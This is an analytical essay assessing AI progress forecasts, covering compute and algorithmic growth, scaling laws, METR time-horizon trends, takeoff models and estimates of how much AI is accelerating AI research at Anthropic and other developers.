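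Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies are based on the first method. The second method is a better guide to what algorithms would achieve if compute stopped growing. The difference also weakens the case for calculating effective compute by multiplication, because part of the gain credited to algorithms would not have occurred without the extra compute.

### The trend of 2018

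Cotra's projection looks cautious compared with one that was popular when she wrote. In OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5-fold a year and about 300,000-fold in total. They thought the trend could well continue for a few more years, but acknowledged that cost would eventually limit it.

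It stopped almost at once. Their largest example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017 that used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Model | Compute if the trend had continued | Actual compute | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ | About 300 times |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 3 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Over 50,000 times |

A training run of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP would cost about $70 trillion at Cotra's price for 2025, more than twice the annual output of the United States. The trend had been possible only because the early runs were small. In 2012 researchers typically trained a model on a few graphics chips, so they could use hundreds of times as many before the cost became a problem.

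Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made this argument in a 2022 Georgetown University report, also called *AI and Compute*. They calculated that if the trend continued, the cost of training the largest models would soon exceed US GDP. They wrote that limited chip supplies and the difficulty of running so many chips together would also slow growth, and they expected AI developers to rely more on better algorithms.

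Lohn and Musser were right that the old trend in compute could not last, although GPT-3 had already fallen far below it before they wrote. Growth slowed from 11.5-fold to about fivefold a year, but even that rate multiplies compute by more than 3,000 in five years. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, so it would have been badly wrong to read their warning as a prediction that compute was about to stop growing. Their emphasis on algorithms has held up better than many compute-based forecasts from around the same time.

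### Was compute the main cause?

Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with seeing that AI would improve mainly through more compute. But in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in what models can do. He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic later clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes the training done after a model has learned to predict text.

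The growth rates make it possible to compare the two accounts. Since effective compute is a product, logarithms divide its growth between the two causes:

share due to physical compute = log(growth in physical compute) ÷ log(growth in effective compute)

| Physical compute per year | Algorithms per year | Share due to physical compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (Astral Codex Ten) | 3-fold | 54% |
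| 5-fold (Epoch AI) | 3-fold | 59% |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 47% |
| 2.6-fold (GPT-3 to a model of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026) | 6-fold | 35% |

Even by Alexander's figures, algorithms account for nearly half of the growth. The last row is closest to Kaplan's description, but it compares models from only two companies, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Kaplan also wrote "most", not "all". Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of secret models, points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶.

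Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, explains that Anthropic needs large amounts of compute for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

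Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the price Cotra projected for 2026, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million, or roughly half a percent of a year's spending at the third-quarter rate. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, so Anthropic's research spending can't be inferred from the total.

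More compute for experiments should also produce better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this relationship, which comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute quadruples and labour stays the same, software progress becomes about 1.9 times as fast. The exponents behind this estimate are rough, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. Some of the progress that Kaplan credits to algorithms therefore probably depended on compute too, used for thousands of experiments rather than one enormous training run.

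Cotra's and Davidson's models can account for all this with a higher rate of algorithmic progress, because their forecasts depend only on the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. But they are much less appealing as forecasting tools now that the largest part of the forecast is algorithmic progress, which outsiders know least about. Outsiders can track chip sales, data centres and budgets and project them a few years ahead, but they can't observe improvements in a company's unpublished methods.

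Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the data for scoring old forecasts. For a standard model, training compute is approximately:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published that its Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies that training took nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When a company keeps these numbers secret, outsiders have to infer them from clues such as what it charges and how many chips it has. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, he cut his estimate of the number of parameters active at a time from 650 billion to 450 billion and halved his estimate of the computing hardware used.

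OpenAI published GPT-3's size, but the sizes of most leading models in 2026 are outsiders' guesses. If those guesses are too high, growth looks faster than it was, whereas overestimating every model by the same factor would leave the growth rate correct. The observed fivefold rate in the first table may therefore be too high, which would make Davidson's forecast of physical compute look better and both forecasters' error on algorithms look worse. Cotra's projection for 2026, about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was at least seven times too high for most of that year's Claude models.

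Even perfect figures for training compute would not be enough to predict how capable a model is. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of general ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The later gains came largely from reinforcement learning. Conversely, METR estimated that OpenAI's models had improved at predicting text four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as they had from 2022 to 2025, but their measured abilities had not sped up to match.

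## Extending trends in measured ability

Forecasters can also plot AI's performance on some measure and extend the curve, without explaining why AI improves. In the 2022 tournament, a simple rule of this kind did at least as well as the participants. Forecasters still have to choose what to measure, which years to use and what shape of curve to draw, and each choice can change a forecast by years.

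### From scaling laws to test scores

The best-known curves for language models come from OpenAI, where Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and measured each one's loss. Loss is the logarithmic score applied to text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, loss fell smoothly as training compute grew:

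loss = (constant ÷ training compute)^0.05

Kaplan and colleagues found that ten times as much compute multiplies a language model's loss by about 0.89. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, but they expected the curve to flatten eventually because nobody can predict text perfectly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a minimum loss to the formula and treats it as a description of only the range that researchers have tested.

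The OpenAI team also calculated how developers should divide additional compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much data. In its 2022 Chinchilla experiments, DeepMind found that both should instead increase about 3.2 times. The Chinchilla model had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and used about the same compute, but it performed better. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, the result that surprised Hypermind's forecasters. Anyone who had extended the 2020 curve would have underestimated what a given amount of compute could achieve, because the curve partly reflected how developers trained models at the time.

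*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Lukas Finnveden, 2020) tried to relate a model's loss to abilities that loss does not measure directly, such as answering science questions. It used published scores for eight models of different sizes, the largest of which was GPT-3. Most scores rose smoothly as loss fell, though arithmetic hardly improved until the largest models. Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would need at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and more likely 100,000 to a million times if developers only made the same kind of model bigger.

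GPT-4's scores, which OpenAI published in 2023, allow a rough check:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 79.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 51.5% | 96.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 77.7% | 87.5% |

GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year for three years, its effective compute was about 1,800 times as high. GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on two of the three benchmarks, so progress came at the early end of Finnveden's range. On the third, WinoGrande, it still scored below people, who get about 94%.

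Average scores over many tasks are easier to extrapolate than scores on single tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) compared models of 36 sizes and found that overall performance follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows. Its predictions for models using ten times as much compute were typically off by about 6 percentage points for a combined score and 18 for an individual task.

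### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon with a set of 170 tasks. One of the shortest was picking out a certain type of file from four names, which takes about three seconds, and one of the longest was speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, which takes eight hours.

METR had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

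chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An AI with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 would succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would therefore be 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

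A model can succeed consistently on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. METR reported that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times used to measure task length also come from people who are new to the project. On a few repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI's results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An AI with a two-hour horizon may therefore fail half of the repairs that a maintainer could finish in 7 to 24 minutes.

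METR's contractors succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and the standard calculation of time horizons ignores the failures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47%. But every variation in that analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If METR misjudges the difficulty of its tasks, it misjudges every model's horizon in much the same way, so the growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon.

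### Choosing a slope

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. They projected that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But o3 was well above the trend line, and the doubling time appeared to be shorter among 2024 models, at 143 days.

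Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether they extend an old, slow trend or a recent, fast one. Over 21 months, a one-hour horizon grows to 8 hours if it doubles every seven months, but to about 38 hours if it doubles every four.

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend in time horizons. The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Some of this acceleration came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower, while GPT-5's was 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper.

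These slopes can now be compared with almost a year of later progress. The projections below start from METR's 5.3-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, on the new tasks.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Projection for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023–2025 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 89 days | 92 hours |

METR published new measurements that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The middle projection was the closest, since a working week is roughly 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had added much longer and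 more open-ended tasks, and because the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, Ajeya Cotra's January forecast for the end of the year looks too low, and her March revision looks too high. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she recalls that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, which she raised to 24 because progress might have sped up. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Cotra then raised her guess to more than 100 hours, which required a doubling roughly every three months, close to the steepest slope in the table.

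The AI Futures Project made a smaller correction. In April 2026, according to the project, its forecasters had just shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5, those rates give 43 and 34 hours, respectively, after a year.

Forecasts can also err by expecting a speed-up too soon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt recalls fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours. Progress had sped up, but the horizon's doubling time had fallen only from 185 days in 2024 to about 135.

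A trend fitted to a short period reflects a real change of pace sooner, but it rests on so few models that one strong release can noticeably change the slope. A forecaster who is unsure which slope will last should therefore give some probability to each. Using a single average, as Todd often did, hides how far apart the possible outcomes are.

The same proportional increase in time horizon may also require more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's data without assuming that multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude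 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which may have exaggerated the pace of progress in those years. This effect can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly afterwards.

### Percentages and S-shaped curves

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, so a straight line fitted to the early scores will underestimate later scores for a while and eventually overestimate them.

The record score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Adding the same number of percentage points each month would have given about 67% by September 2026. Extending the trend in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), would have given about 89%. The actual score was 94%, about 27 points above the first estimate and 5 above the second.

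When scores are near the top of the scale, the same mistake makes forecasts too high. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real problems in public software projects. The record was 72% when some respondents to the AI 2025 survey made their forecasts. The median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, but the best model reached 81%. On the straightened scale, going from 72% to 88% takes about as much progress as going from 47% to 72%.

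*AI 2027* was also too optimistic about this benchmark. Aaron Staley pointed out in a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) that the record was about 75%, while the scenario required 85% by the end of that month.

The benchmark caused some of the trouble. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful. Many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores, and models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises them. If the tests for 15% of the problems accept only the expected answer, a programmer who solves every problem correctly could score as low as 85%, but a model that remembers those answers can score higher. So it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 81% and 88% reflects slower progress in programming.

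METR's tasks have a related weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell within the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time. Most of these were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. Solving one or two more of them could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon even if the model hadn't improved similarly at other work.

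### Work that is hard to score

Nearly all these trends come from tasks that a computer can mark. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", based on factors such as whether conditions changed during the task or the AI had limited resources. AI did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

If the same is true of real work, a trend on tidy tasks gives dates that are too early by a fixed amount:

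delay = doubling time × log₂(tidy horizon ÷ real-work horizon)

With a four-month doubling time, a real-work horizon ten times shorter means a delay of about 13 months.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger and growing. He compared an extension of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extension gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When he compared the same models on both sides, the gap fell to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. A fixed 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months, but Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

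Four months is a short time for measuring growth, and the 26.7 hours is an estimate from scores on other benchmarks, because METR had not measured it directly. Naam discusses another objection, that real work includes requests nobody could fulfil. If 15% of requests are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Some of the gap may also come from comparing AI with employees who know the project, since METR's contractors took much longer than its maintainers. These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to remove it.

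Hong (2026) describes Epoch AI's November trial in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Even these two models, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, fell short of the standard for an employee. This evidence comes from one small organisation, and it does not show how quickly the models are approaching that standard.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Computers can't check such work the way they can check a proof, so skill at choosing a research question may improve more slowly than skill at programming.

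It is unclear what a time horizon would measure for very long tasks. Cotra notes that people usually split a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks each. If that always worked, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, and a one-year horizon would require little additional ability. Cotra doubts that it would work completely, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring how long a large team, rather than one person, would need to finish a task.

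## Modelling how AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that its causes will continue as before. Takeoff models drop this assumption for AI research. In these models, AI does part of the research, which makes AI more capable and so able to do a larger part. The speed of this loop depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

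### Davidson's model

Davidson assumed in 2023 that the share of cognitive tasks AI can do depends on the effective compute used to train it. His best guess was that 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms would produce AI that could do 20% of these tasks, and that 10³⁶ FLOP would produce AI that could do all of them. Takeoff is the time it takes to cross this gap of four orders of magnitude:

takeoff time = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ average orders of magnitude gained per year

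yearly gain = gain from software + gain from FLOP per dollar + gain from spending

Davidson had only weak evidence about the size of the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Comparing the brains and abilities of people and animals suggested about two orders of magnitude. He settled on four but thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

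He then estimated how much AI would speed up research. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so research speeds up by at least this much:

minimum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

AI can also do far more of its own tasks than people ever did. This helps only up to a point, because the tasks that people still do hold back everything else. With unlimited AI labour, the limit is:

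maximum speed-up = (1 ÷ (1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how well plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. It is negative here, and the further it falls below zero, the tighter the bottleneck. Davidson chose −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of the tasks then makes research 2 to 8 times as fast, and automating three quarters makes it 4 to 64 times as fast.

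Working against this are diminishing returns, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Davidson fitted this relationship to past data:

software efficiency ∝ (all research done so far)^1.25

Doubling the total amount of research multiplies efficiency by about 2.4. But each doubling takes as much work as all the research before it, so effort has to keep growing to keep progress steady. Researchers also need chips for experiments and machines for hardware research. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers without extra equipment would speed up hardware research by at most about 100 times.

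The length of takeoff changed greatly as he added these effects:

| Version of the model | Takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model with no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model with AI doing part of the research | 5 years |
| Median when the inputs are uncertain | 3 years |

The last row comes from 10,000 runs of the model, each with different inputs, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Takeoff took less than about ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth.

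The AI investment boom came years earlier than Davidson's model predicted. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" and put large sums into AI once it could automate about 6% of tasks, which he expected around 2034, according to Astral Codex Ten. Companies were already investing nearly $1 trillion a year by 2026.

The model can also produce odd results. If a user decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the requirement for 20% automation alone, the investment boom arrives about two and a half years earlier. Harder final tasks should not make the early ones easier, but the model's formula spaces out all the tasks using the same two settings. Widening the spread above 20% therefore widens it below 20% too, which lowers the compute needed for the earliest tasks.

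### New growth rates and a new guess

In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with two changes. He raised the growth rate of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, the rate Epoch AI had measured. He also cut the effective compute required for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the best AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Those systems had used the equivalent of only roughly 10²⁷ FLOP.

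| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Judged share of tasks only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The starting date is 2040 rather than Davidson's 2043 because it comes from a single run with his best guesses. Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending and built three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. The average of these dates is about 2030.

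The new guess about automation therefore moved the date further than the new measurements did. Crox called the 2.5% share for 2024 hard to support with data and considered anything from 1% to 10%. Going from 2.5% to 100% takes about 5.3 doublings, and his requirement is about 5.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the models of 2024. Each doubling therefore takes roughly ten times as much effective compute, or about a year of growth at the measured rate. Starting from 1.25% in 2024 would move the date about a year later, and starting from 5% would move it about a year earlier.

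By December 2026, the fast and slow scenarios looked wrong. In the fast scenario, AI would automate every task by the end of that year. In the slow one, AI would not speed up AI research significantly until the early 2030s. In the middle scenario, AI would be able to automate at least 20% of research tasks by the end of 2026 but would hardly affect the overall pace until 2028.

### The AI Futures Model

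The AI Futures Project published a model in December 2025. It forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher, and then Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Like Davidson's model, it simulates how AI's help changes the growth of effective compute, but it starts from coding and research inside AI companies rather than from a share of the whole economy's tasks.

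The team originally estimated how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs by extending METR's time horizon until it reached a required length. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also assumed that the horizon would double faster.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
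|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

A fixed doubling time would give later dates than these. The longest 80% horizon in April was about 1.5 hours, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 10.4 more doublings. At Kokotajlo's new rate of four months per doubling, that would happen in late 2029. His mid-2028 median therefore depends on doubling times getting shorter. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that people disagree strongly about how much shorter they will get, and that it is unclear whether any particular horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

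In that August update, they added two alternatives, one using AI companies' revenue and one using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer uplift and assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

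| Input changed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

The forecast date is most sensitive to current uplift, which seems like the easiest input to measure. Varying uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the date by more than two and a half years.

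Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the settings for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if separate teams had chosen them.

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that the use of AI was making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. If a rival model had given it a 20% chance, this result would have raised the rival's odds relative to Kokotajlo's version by a factor of at least five.

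The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026 made the forecast later, because growth between the two points was then less steep. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

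Filtering makes sense if the model was right and an unlikely future happened, but if the model was wrong, the few simulations that remain contain the same mistakes. The filtered forecast also depends entirely on METR's estimate being close to the truth.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

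The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

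METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica notes METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. If 80% is right, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up implies that AI alone is speeding up progress by roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times. At the low end, the AI Futures Project's August model would have needed little correction.

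Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's public estimate was lower. In August it announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

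In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the faster progress. The blogger points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale training in reasoning a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also credits reasoning models with the acceleration on three of four measures of ability.

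This explanation fits part of METR's account, since METR thought causes other than AI assistance had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The two differ on what has kept progress fast since then. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating as its models improve, but if the cause was a new training method, progress should continue at the new rate or slow as the method matures.

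The blogger dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's large Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted quite well. But about a year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to show clearly whether growth is still accelerating.

Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because AI writes most of its production code too. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its progress and that its index of ability had risen at a steady rate. On 29 November, however, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if discoveries are getting harder, because a company might then need more and more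 help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work than the October figures covered.

### More code than progress

A company can produce much more code without making much faster progress. The figures below come from different groups and months, but they show how much the estimated speedup depends on what is measured.

| Measure | Speed-up |
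|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own uplift, April 2026 | 4 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimates, autumn 2026 | About 12 times |
| Greenblatt's estimates of AI research labour, 2026 | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| METR's experiment with software developers | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| AI's contribution to Anthropic's overall pace | About 1.7 times |

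Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) likewise reports that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not keep pace with those measures.

Staff surveys also have problems. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds that software engineers in a METR study greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR's more recent experiment probably underestimated how much AI helped, because developers who expected it to help them a lot were less willing to take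 part and do some tasks without it.

Even an accurate estimate of the increase in labour would overstate the speed-up in progress. Labour has an exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, so 1.6 times as much labour makes software progress only about 1.3 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of the growth in effective compute, overall progress becomes about 1.15 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

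Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, ran the calculation backwards from METR's doubling. Because training compute had not sped up, she estimated that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. She assumed that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which means that labour has to rise by the square of that figure:

labour uplift = (speed-up in algorithms)² = 4 to 9 times

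Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times. This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, but the survey is unreliable, and Cotra thought her own figure could be substantially too high or too low.

Under Davidson's formula, a tenfold uplift would mean that AI had automated between 54% and 90% of researchers' tasks, far more than the 20% in Crox's middle scenario for the end of 2026. If Anthropic's AI has automated much less than 54%, either the speed-up has another cause or AI speeds up research in ways that the share of tasks automated does not measure.

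### The dispute over bottlenecks

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is among those who expect a slower takeoff. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. A reader who now trusts both equally should favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to one if no such explosion happens before 2029, and Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to one if it does.

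Sceptics argue that research has bottlenecks, parts that cannot go much faster however many AI researchers a company has. A training run may take months, and new chips require factories. Astral Codex Ten describes their picture as a few thousand AIs doing all the work that can be done at once, then waiting for the next training run to finish.

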